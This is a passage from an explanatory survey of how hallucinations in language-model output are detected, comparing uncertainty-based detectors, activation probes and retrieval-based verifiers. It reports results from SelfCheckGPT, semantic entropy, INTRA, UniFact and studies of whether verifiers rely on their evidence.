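Manakul and colleagues tested both on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, most of them about people. They measured success with PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. To calculate it, we sort the claims from most to least suspect. At each false claim, we note what share of the claims up to and including that one are false, and PR-AUC is roughly the average of those shares. The earlier example for AUC had two false claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The shares are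 1/1 and 2/3, so the PR-AUC is 0.83, which happens to equal the AUC. With ten copies of each true claim, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the PR-AUC would fall to 0.58 because more true claims would come before the second false one.

A detector that guesses at random therefore has a PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are false. In the GPT-3 passages, 73% of the sentences contained an error, so random guessing scores 73 out of 100. The last column below shows results on a harder test, which counts only badly wrong sentences as errors and leaves out passages that GPT-3 made up entirely.

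| Method | All false sentences | Badly wrong sentences, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA 30B's token probabilities, average | 75.4 | 30.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| The same language model given a Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 |

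For detecting all false sentences, using 20 samples worked about as well as using the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. On the harder test, using the paragraph scored 12 points higher. The correct paragraph was chosen in advance, so the comparison leaves out the retrieval errors that a real search would make.

In the LLaMA row, the probabilities came from a different model than the one that wrote the text, and the result was barely better than guessing. Manakul and colleagues think this is because models phrase things differently, so a word that is ordinary for one can be improbable for another.

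### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between meanings instead of between words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it for answers to questions. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

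If $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$ for question $x$, then

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can be used instead.

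Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question, on five sets of questions and six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all released by 2023. It had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping the samples by meaning.

The grouping step can make mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the program put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

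### Asking the model, and reading its activations

Another method is to ask the model whether a statement is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, called one form of this P(True). The model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the score is the probability the model gives to "True". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the second prompt also lists the other sampled answers and includes up to 20 worked examples. This version had an average AUC of 0.70 and seemed to improve with larger models. A simpler method uses the word the model writes, "true" or "false", instead of the probability.

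A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes an early one called SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023. They ran statements labelled true or false through two models with about 7 billion parameters each, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict the labels from those activations. To check that the probe hadn't just learned about particular subjects, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

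These methods have different requirements, and not all of them work on a claim from an unknown author.

| Method | What it needs | Can it check a stranger's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from a model | Yes, but they describe how a model reads the claim |
| Agreement among samples | The prompt, the generator and several more answers | Not directly |
| Semantic entropy | The same, and a way to compare meanings | Not directly |
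| Asking the model | A model that can follow the instruction | Yes |
| Probe | Hidden activations and labelled training claims | Yes |

If a paragraph came from an unknown chatbot, we usually don't have the prompt or the model, so we can't collect more answers to compare. A probe doesn't need the original prompt or model, because we can run any sentence through any open model.

A program can partly get around the problem by turning the claim into a question. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes ConFactCheck, a program that picks out names, dates and numbers from a text, writes a question about each, and gives the questions to a language model. This model can be different from the one that wrote the text. In one example, the text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. The model's answer has 2022 instead of 2006, so the program flags the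 dates. It also flags a fact if the five most likely tokens in the answer have nearly equal probabilities.

In eight tests, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets each, ConFactCheck had a higher PR-AUC than the language-model version of SelfCheckGPT in three, tied in one and was lower in four. On one of the datasets, it averaged about four model calls per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. It scored 86 and 85 on the GPT-3 passages, although neither checking model had written them. When a different model wrote the text, the method tests what the checking model has learned and gives no information about the writing model's confidence.

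### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and two good answers may mention different ones. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) therefore split each answer into atomic claims before measuring agreement. For each claim, an entailment model estimated how strongly each of ten other answers to the same prompt supported it. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and two Gemini 2.5 models on 500 biographies and 400 questions about science and geography.

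This simple method had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other questions. More complicated methods, which mapped the links between all the claims and all the answers, raised the AUC by less than 0.01. Scoring whole sentences instead of claims was less accurate, and using more than five extra answers barely helped.

An AUC in this range is still useful for editing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the least consistent half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. However, for every 100 original claims, this would remove about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. That is reasonable for someone who wants a short, reliable summary, but it is a poor way to decide which statements are false.

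Asking a new question about each claim worked much worse, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the program asks for her profession, the model may answer comedian, writer or presenter, which are all correct, but the program counts the variation as doubt. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives away the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had more success with a similar method on biographies by GPT-4, possibly because they split the text into larger pieces.

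### Checking any claim without retrieval

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can check claims from any source using stored knowledge instead of search. Their checker receives one atomic claim, without the prompt or the surrounding text, and returns a score for how likely it is to be true. They compared 18 methods using Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini.

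The test used nine datasets with 52,668 claims in total. Three contain simple sentences made mostly from templates, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Four contain claims written by language models, including one about subjects of varying fame (PopQA) and one about subjects missing from Wikipedia (Wild Hallucinations). AVeriTeC and X-Fact contain claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and X-Fact covers 25 languages. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a language model to remove claims that made no sense on their own, such as "He rose to international fame."

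Their own method, INTRA, combines activations from several layers. It first runs the claim through the model, as if it were the model's reply to the instruction "Generate true statement". For each layer $l$, it then takes a weighted average of the activations $\mathbf{h}_l(y_i)$ over all the tokens $y_i$ in the claim:

$$\mathbf{h}_l(y) = \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\,\mathbf{h}_l(y_i), \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_l(y_i))}{\sum_k \exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_l(y_k))}$$

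Training sets the vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, which decides how much weight each token gets. Next, a simple classifier with weights $\mathbf{W}$ turns the average into a probability that the claim is true, according to that layer:

$$p_l = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_l(y))$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The last step combines the layers:

$$\text{INTRA}(y) = \sum_{l} \beta_l\, q(p_l) + b$$

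The function $q$ puts the layers' scores on a common scale, and training sets the weights $\beta_l$ and the constant $b$. INTRA uses only the middle third of the layers. With Llama, which has 32 layers, this gave an average AUC of 77.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 74.4 for a single middle layer and 65.3 for the earliest layers.

All the training claims came from PopQA, and none came from the other eight datasets. The PopQA test claims had different subjects and question templates from the training claims but were otherwise similar.

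In the retrieval baseline, the same model uses five snippets from a Google search to judge whether the claim is true. Each cell below shows INTRA's AUC first and the baseline's second.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 89.3 / 72.8 | 86.5 / 76.0 | 84.0 / 78.0 |
| Wild Hallucinations | 73.5 / 71.0 | 69.3 / 70.0 | 69.9 / 66.0 |
| UHead (claims by Mistral 7B) | 66.4 / 72.7 | 60.1 / 75.0 | 61.9 / 71.0 |
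| Common Claims (by GPT-3) | 75.0 / 73.3 | 69.1 / 73.0 | 66.1 / 73.0 |
| Cities | 99.0 / 98.4 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 91.7 / 95.0 |
| Companies | 93.0 / 89.0 | 84.1 / 87.0 | 76.4 / 87.0 |
| CounterFact | 79.1 / 74.3 | 72.4 / 75.0 | 61.0 / 74.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 66.7 / 74.4 | 56.2 / 77.0 | 55.8 / 72.0 |
| X-Fact | 57.1 / 73.3 | 58.7 / 73.0 | 58.3 / 73.0 |
| **Average AUC** | 77.7 / 77.7 | 72.8 / 78.2 | 69.5 / 76.5 |
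| **Average PR-AUC** | 73.1 / 70.1 | 69.3 / 69.6 | 64.6 / 67.1 |

With Llama, INTRA matched retrieval on average AUC and beat it by three points on PR-AUC. With Ministral, the two were almost level on PR-AUC, but retrieval had a clearly higher AUC. With Phi-4-mini, retrieval scored higher on both. These averages include PopQA, which raises INTRA's results relative to retrieval's. On the eight datasets that were new to INTRA, retrieval had the higher average AUC with all three models, by 2.1 points with Llama, 7.4 with Ministral and 8.7 with Phi-4-mini.

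Retrieval's largest leads over INTRA were mostly on the claims from professional fact-checkers, where INTRA was often only slightly better than chance. Some of that lead may be artificial, since a search for a well-known claim can return the published fact-check. But a better search system would probably have led by more, because the baseline read snippets instead of pages, and its prompt asked for a brief explanation and a verdict of "true" or "false", but not for a probability. If the verdict was its only score, it couldn't rank one suspect claim above another, which can lower both measures.

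A larger model performs better on stored knowledge alone. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without searching, higher than any of the three small models averaged with search results. But on X-Fact it scored 62.8, about ten points below the small models with search.

INTRA's practical advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, it took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 950 for the retrieval baseline. It could therefore screen every sentence of a long text, leaving only the doubtful ones to be checked by search. This fits Alansari and Luqman's advice to combine trained detectors with retrieval. However, the screening would miss any falsehood that INTRA scored as true.

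How well probes work also depends heavily on their training data and the model. One of the 18 methods, the mass-mean probe, separates true from false statements using the difference between the model's average activations for each. With Llama, it had an AUC of 99.9 on Cities, the dataset its inventors used, but only 56.3 on Wild Hallucinations. With Ministral, it scored 58.0 even on Cities. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned some of these methods to familiar datasets.

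### Rare facts and recent events

Low probability is a poor sign of falsehood when the subject is obscure. A sentence about a little-known composer contains names the model has rarely seen, so it gets a low probability whether or not it is true. When Vazhentsev and colleagues grouped PopQA claims by how well known their subjects were, they found that token probabilities worked better for famous subjects and failed for the least-known ones. INTRA did best in every group, but it had been trained on other PopQA claims.

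Events after a model's training are a harder problem because the weights contain no record of them. A model trained before the 2024 Paris Olympics may name Tokyo as the latest Summer host every time it is asked, even after the Paris games. Drawing more samples would then only add agreement on the wrong answer. A probe of the activations can't find a fact the model never learned, but a search can find it immediately.

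### The confidently repeated falsehood

All methods that use a model's uncertainty to detect errors assume that the model is less certain when it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they can change when the same prompt runs again. They state that semantic entropy doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception.

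Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models make self-consistent errors, which they define as wrong answers for which 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. As models got larger, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models, at least in these model families.

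The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. The probes were trained only on trivia questions.

| Method | Wrong answers that vary | The same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the generator | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probes on the generator and a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

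The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from the definition. If every sample has the same meaning, there is only one group and the entropy is zero, so a self-consistent error can never look more doubtful than a correct answer. The drop for the probe is more informative, because a probe could have detected some other sign of falsehood. It did detect some signal, but much less than for errors that varied across samples.

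Learned falsehoods are only one source of confident errors. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty can often reveal errors caused by missing knowledge, excessive randomness or unfaithful generation, but seldom those caused by wrong stored knowledge, for which it recommends adding retrieval. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models also make errors with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) describes how to find such errors by first confirming that the model can answer a question, then rewording the prompt slightly, as an ordinary user might, and looking for wrong answers with a certainty above a set threshold. Asking the question in several different ways might help detect these errors, but repeating the same prompt probably wouldn't.

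A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Differences in method may explain why Pavlíček and colleagues found largely shared errors in models from different companies. They counted only claims that both models got wrong, and both models read the same evidence and chose from four verdicts. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, and the larger Llama model presumably answered many of them correctly.

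To use this difference, Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined its score with the first probe's. The gain depended on the second model. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the generator's own probe had an AUC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUC to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the AUC was 0.869 and the best setting gave no weight to the generator's activations, so the larger model's activations were more useful for detecting these errors than the generator's own.

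## Which approach finds more errors in the same text?

Checkers that use internal signals are hard to compare with checkers that use outside evidence across separate studies, because the questions, models and labels differ. In December 2025, Su and colleagues published UniFact, a test that runs both kinds of checker on the same answers. Neither kind was better overall, and combining them usually helped.

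### How UniFact works

UniFact has six sets of 500 questions. Most questions in the TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA sets are about a single fact. Two other sets, from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, contain comparison questions, such as which of two bands formed first. The "bridge" set, also from 2WikiMultihopQA, has questions that depend on an intermediate fact, such as who directed a film.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered the questions in at most 30 tokens. Qwen2.5 32B then labelled each answer by comparing it with the known answer and a passage of evidence. Four students reviewed 1,602 of these labels, excluding refusals. They agreed with 97.4% of Qwen2.5 32B's "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of its "correct" labels.

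The checkers have no access to the known answers. Thirteen of them are detectors that use internal signals, including token probabilities, agreement among samples, and probes. The other four are verifiers, which search 21 million short Wikipedia passages and keep the three that BM25 ranks highest. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

| Verifier | Search query | Model that reads the passages |
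|---|---|---|
| LLM-Q | The question | Qwen2.5 32B |
| LLM-QA | The question and the answer | Qwen2.5 32B |
| BERT-Q | The question | BERT, trained on answers the judge had labelled |
| BERT-QA | The question and the answer | BERT, trained in the same way |

### No clear winner

The next table gives the AUC of the best detector and the best verifier on each set of questions.

| Questions | Llama: detector | Llama: verifier | Qwen: detector | Qwen: verifier |
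|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | **0.699** | 0.649 | **0.721** | 0.590 |
| Comparison (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.765 | **0.781** | **0.745** | 0.640 |
| Comparison (HotpotQA) | **0.754** | 0.741 | 0.728 | **0.769** |
| NQ-Open | **0.763** | 0.754 | 0.705 | **0.747** |
| PopQA | 0.804 | **0.826** | **0.813** | 0.762 |
| TriviaQA | **0.767** | 0.736 | 0.745 | **0.812** |

The best detector beat the best verifier on four of the six sets for Llama and three of the six for Qwen. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, because with 500 answers, about half of them wrong, an AUC near 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

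The comparison also favours the detectors because the best of 13 methods is more likely to score well by chance than the best of four. In practice, someone would have to choose one method in advance. The detector with the highest average over all 12 columns of results is LNPE, which measures the model's uncertainty about an answer and adjusts for the answer's length. Its average of 0.688 is practically the same as the 0.690 of BERT-QA, the best verifier on average.

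Su and colleagues conclude that verifiers are more stable than detectors when the generator changes, but this is true of only some detectors. P(True), a detector that asks the model whether its own answer is true, averaged 0.45 on Llama's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. The detector LNPE changed by only 0.05 between the two models, slightly less than the verifiers BERT-QA and LLM-QA.

They also report that adding the answer to the search query consistently helped. It improved LLM-based verification in nine of 12 cases, but BERT-based verification in only six. BERT's average hardly changed, possibly because BERT had learned from the judge's labels which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, and so depended less on the passages.

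UniFact may understate what detectors can do. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same methods on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For answers by Llama 3 8B, it reports an AUC of 0.80 for semantic entropy and 0.73 for P(True). UniFact reports 0.53 and 0.39 for TriviaQA answers by the similar Llama 3.1 8B. On PopQA, UniFact's scores for the two methods are 0.31 and 0.29, so reversing the methods' rankings would have given about 0.7. Results that far below chance suggest a problem with the set-up. UniFact also cut answers off at 30 tokens and drew only five extra samples, which may have hurt some of the detectors.

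### Do they find different errors?

Two checkers with the same AUC may still catch different errors. Su and colleagues compared pairs of checkers using three measures. Suppose both checkers judge $n$ answers. Only the first is right on $a$ of them, only the second is right on $b$, and neither is right on $d$. The measures are then

$$\text{ACS} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{ASG} = \frac{\min(a,b)}{n}, \qquad \text{AECR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\right)$$

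The average complementarity score (ACS) is the share of answers on which exactly one checker is right. The average synergy gain (ASG) is how much accuracy would rise over the better checker's if we always knew which of the two to trust. The average error correction rate (AECR) is how often one checker is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions.

In a set of 100 answers, for example, both checkers might be right on 50, only the first on 20, only the second on 15, and neither on 15. The ACS is then 35% and the ASG is 15%. The first checker is right on 20 of the second's 35 errors (57%), and the second is right on 15 of the first's 30 errors (50%), so the AECR is about 54%.

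| Pair | ACS | ASG | AECR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors | 31.5% | 11.8% | 50.3% |
| Two verifiers | 37.9% | 10.2% | 49.6% |
| One detector and one verifier | 42.8% | 14.4% | 63.4% |

When a detector was wrong, a verifier was therefore right fairly often, and vice versa. A second checker of the same kind did no better on the first one's errors than a coin flip, which would be right on 50% of them. The published figures imply that a typical checker was right on about two-thirds of all answers, so if the errors of detectors and verifiers were completely independent, we would expect each to be right on about two-thirds of the other's errors. The 63% is close to that.

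Some of the difference comes from the choice of methods. Four of the 13 detectors are versions of SelfCheckGPT, and the four verifiers form two pairs, with the members of each pair differing only in their search query. Close variants are likely to make the same mistakes, which lowers the scores when two detectors or two verifiers are paired. The three measures also depend on the thresholds used to turn each checker's output into a yes-or-no verdict. The ASG is an upper limit, because no real system can determine in advance which checker is right.

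### Failed searches and varied wording

An example from UniFact illustrates why the errors differ. The question was where the theme song from "SWAT" came from. The model's answer named Michel Legrand and Al Burton, but the composer was Barry De Vorzon. Searching with the question alone found nothing about the composer, and the verifier accepted the false answer. When the query also included the answer, the search found a passage naming De Vorzon, and the verifier rejected the answer. Adding the answer may have helped because it spelled the title "S.W.A.T.", as the passage does, and the search works by matching words.

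Another question was who plays Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch film. The model correctly named Taylor Momsen, but the search found no passage about her and the verifier flagged the answer. This verdict follows from the prompt, although Su and colleagues describe such verdicts as erratic. The verifier was instructed to count any information missing from the passages as a hallucination, which merges "refuted" with "not enough information" (NEI). The verifier did depart from its instructions when it accepted the S.W.A.T. answer without evidence.

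Detectors don't need a search, but they can confuse variation in wording with uncertainty about the facts. When asked who directed the western *Stagecoach*, the model correctly answered John Ford and added that the film is considered one of the greatest westerns. That remark could be worded in many ways, so the uncertainty was high and the detector flagged the answer. Short, fixed answers, such as the number of US states, didn't cause this problem. A detector that scored only the name "John Ford" would probably have avoided the mistake.

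Missing a confident error is arguably a detector's more serious weakness, but Su and colleagues give no example of it. Kim and colleagues measured it with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in many ways and separated the errors into two kinds. Correctable errors were fixed by at least one rewording, while persistent errors were fixed by none and the model never expressed doubt about them. When the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based methods missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. Results varied widely between methods, and only 4% of the wrong answers were persistent in this setting. Methods that used external knowledge caught both kinds at similar rates, as we would expect if their verdicts don't depend on the model's confidence.

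### Combining the two

Su and colleagues tried two ways of combining detectors and verifiers. The simpler one averages their scores:

$$S_{\text{hybrid}} = 0.5\,S_{\text{HD}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{FV}}$$

Here $S_{\text{HD}}$ is the detector's score and $S_{\text{FV}}$ is the verifier's, both adjusted so that higher means more suspect. They tested four such pairs.

The other method, the pipeline, checks the evidence first. LLM-QA retrieves passages and returns "supported", "contradicted" or NEI. The pipeline accepts either of the first two verdicts, but if the verdict is NEI, it uses LNPE's score instead. In the Grinch example, a failed search would then lead to a check of the model's uncertainty instead of an automatic flag.

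The table gives average AUCs over the six sets of questions, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNPE alone | 0.715 | 0.661 | 0.688 |
| LLM-QA alone | 0.618 | 0.684 | 0.651 |
| BERT-QA alone | 0.721 | 0.660 | 0.690 |
| LLM-QA and LNPE, averaged | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.716 |
| BERT-Q and LNPE, averaged | 0.769 | 0.702 | 0.735 |
| Pipeline | 0.790 | 0.725 | 0.758 |

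The pipeline's average is nearly 0.07 higher than that of the best single method. On Llama's answers, the pipeline also did much better than averaging the scores of the same verifier and detector. The difference was largest on PopQA, where averaging scored 0.539 and the pipeline scored 0.809. PopQA has many obscure subjects, where searches often fail, so a separate NEI verdict should be especially useful there. But on Qwen's answers, averaging did just as well as the pipeline.

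Su and colleagues write that hybrids "consistently" perform best, which overstates the results. A hybrid had the highest AUC in 10 of the 12 columns, but that counts whichever of the five hybrids did best in each column. The pipeline alone beat every individual method in seven of the 12. On Qwen's answers to the bridge questions, the pipeline scored 0.496 and its two parts, LLM-QA and LNPE, scored 0.505 and 0.495, all about the same as guessing. MIND, a detector that reads the model's activations, scored 0.721 on the same answers. Averaging it with BERT-QA gave 0.724, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

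A combination therefore needs at least one part that works on the text being checked. Choosing the right parts requires labelled answers from the generator, and a team might have to choose again when it changes models.

### What other comparisons found

UniFact is a narrow test because it uses answers of one or two sentences from fairly small models released in 2024, and its verifiers receive only three short passages from a basic word-matching search. There seems to be no direct replication, but several other studies have compared checking by internal signals with checking against evidence on the same text.

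On TriviaQA, Yaldiz and colleagues found that a method using Google Search did worse than most detectors. It had an AUC of 0.67 on answers by Llama 3 8B and 0.78 on answers by GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.80 and 0.81 for semantic entropy. LARS, which learns from labelled answers how to turn token probabilities into a score, reached 0.86 and 0.85. But they tested only one search method on these questions, and a model's stored knowledge should work best on trivia about well-known subjects.

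An earlier comparison used longer text. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed claim-conditioned probability, which tries to ignore uncertainty about wording and about what to mention next. For each word, an entailment model compares the sentence so far with versions that use other likely words. The score is

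$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradicts})}$$

Suppose a model has written "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in" and gives "physics" a probability of 0.3, "chemistry" 0.2 and "1903" 0.5. If it writes "physics", and the entailment model classifies "chemistry" as a contradiction, the score for "physics" is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The calculation excludes "1903" because a year would start a different kind of claim. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the scores of all its words.

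On 100 human-labelled claims from biographies written by Vicuna 13B, this method had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore, which could consult Wikipedia. This is impressive for a method that doesn't use search, but the sample is small and the biographies were of very famous people. FActScore was also at a disadvantage if it gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

Other results favour giving the model evidence. On the nine datasets that Vazhentsev and colleagues used to test INTRA, adding Google snippets raised the average AUC of each model's ratings of the claims by 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.06 for Ministral 8B and 0.07 for Phi-4-mini. Each model was tested both with and without the snippets, which makes the gain easier to attribute to the search.

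The advantage can be larger when the right text is already available. *SIRIN* (2026) reports tests on RAGTruth, a dataset of text that language models wrote from supplied documents. The tests measure faithfulness to those documents, so retrieval can't fail.

| Checker | Answers to questions | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe of hidden activations | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
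| Qwen3 4B, not trained for the task | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, not trained for the task | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained for the task | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

The trained text checker beat the best probe by 0.055 to 0.09, but without training, the same 4-billion-parameter model did clearly worse than the probes. Good evidence is therefore not enough if the verifier is bad at comparing it with the text.

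*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) shows most clearly how much a weak search can lower a verifier's accuracy. It kept the verifier the same and changed only the evidence. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, the verifier was right on 24 with three passages from a single word-matching search, 30 when it could ask for a second search, and 55 with the annotators' evidence. On 55 climate claims, it was right on 33 with one search, 31 with the option of a second, and 39 with the annotators' evidence. These samples are small, but the gap on AVeriTeC is far larger than the usual differences between detectors and verifiers in UniFact, so a better search might well have changed which of them did better there.

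Searching also takes time and costs money, which is a reason to use the model's own knowledge first. *FIRE* (2024) describes a system that searches only when the model is unsure. On average, it cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 and the cost of running the model by a factor of 7.6, with slightly better accuracy. UniFact's pipeline instead searches first, for every answer. This is more expensive, but it can catch a falsehood the model is sure of if the search finds the right page.

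## Does a language-model verifier use the evidence it is given?

A verifier can return the right verdict without using its evidence. The wording of the claim may be enough to predict the verdict, or the model may have learned the fact in training. Accuracy doesn't show whether the verifier used the evidence, so researchers remove or change the evidence and check whether the verdict changes.

### Guessing from the claim alone

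Small classifiers had this problem before large language models did. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. The model labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for giving the same answer every time. A leading system that was also given the evidence scored only about eight points higher.

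Most of the clues came from how annotators wrote false claims. They often added a negation to a true sentence, so 83% of the uses of "did not" and 88% of the uses of "failed to" in the training claims were in refuted ones. The claim that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers fits this pattern. Knowledge of the world seems to have helped less, since a simpler claim-only classifier scored 57.3% with word representations learned from ordinary text and 54.1% with random ones.

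To remove these clues, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 FEVER pairs. In one original pair, the claim is that Aristotle spent time in Athens, and the evidence is that he joined Plato's Academy there. The new claim is that he did not visit Athens, and the new evidence, which is invented, is that he never went. Each claim agrees with its own evidence and conflicts with the other's. Each claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that guessed from the claim alone would score 50%. BERT, now trained with evidence, scored 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new pairs.

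Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) applied the idea on a larger scale in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. Their dataset, VitaminC, uses edits to Wikipedia. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they wrote, where possible, one claim that only the old version supports and one that only the new version supports. For example, one edit changed the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the new sentence refutes the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million, which the old sentence supports. The dataset also includes some invented edits to FEVER evidence, bringing the total to 488,904 claim-sentence pairs.

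A classifier trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in just 56% of cases when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, while accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell only from 95.1% to 94.2%. Two classifiers with almost the same accuracy therefore differed greatly in how much they used the evidence. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) also uses VitaminC to study this, taking 5,227 pairs of cases in which the correct verdict changes only because a number in the evidence does.

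Removing evidence instead tests whether a model can detect that it no longer has enough. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted sentences or phrases from the evidence and asked people whether the rest still settled the claim. For example, evidence that a writer revised a screenplay doesn't establish that the writer heavily revised it. Three small classifiers detected that the evidence was insufficient 63% of the time when a date was missing, but only 21% of the time when an adverb such as "heavily" was missing. Training on evidence with parts removed helped, as it later did with much larger models.

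### Removing the evidence a model cites

A large language model can also ignore the evidence because it learned the fact in training. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on claims from FEVEROUS, another Wikipedia dataset, without giving them any evidence. The sample had equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, and the models were right on 61% to 64%. With the annotated evidence, they were right on 76% to 82%. The evidence helped, but these averages don't show which verdicts depended on it.

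In September 2026, Deng and colleagues proposed a more direct test. The verifier receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the sentences it relied on. The program deletes those sentences and asks again, repeating this for four rounds. If a verdict depended on the cited evidence, and nothing else in the list settles the claim, the next answer should be NEI.

One example is the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program removed the supporting sentence, Llama 3 8B kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

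All the test claims have the label "supported" or "refuted", so a correct verdict after the evidence has gone is a bad sign. If $a_0$ is the accuracy with the full list and $a_1$ is the accuracy after one deletion, immediate sensitivity is

$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

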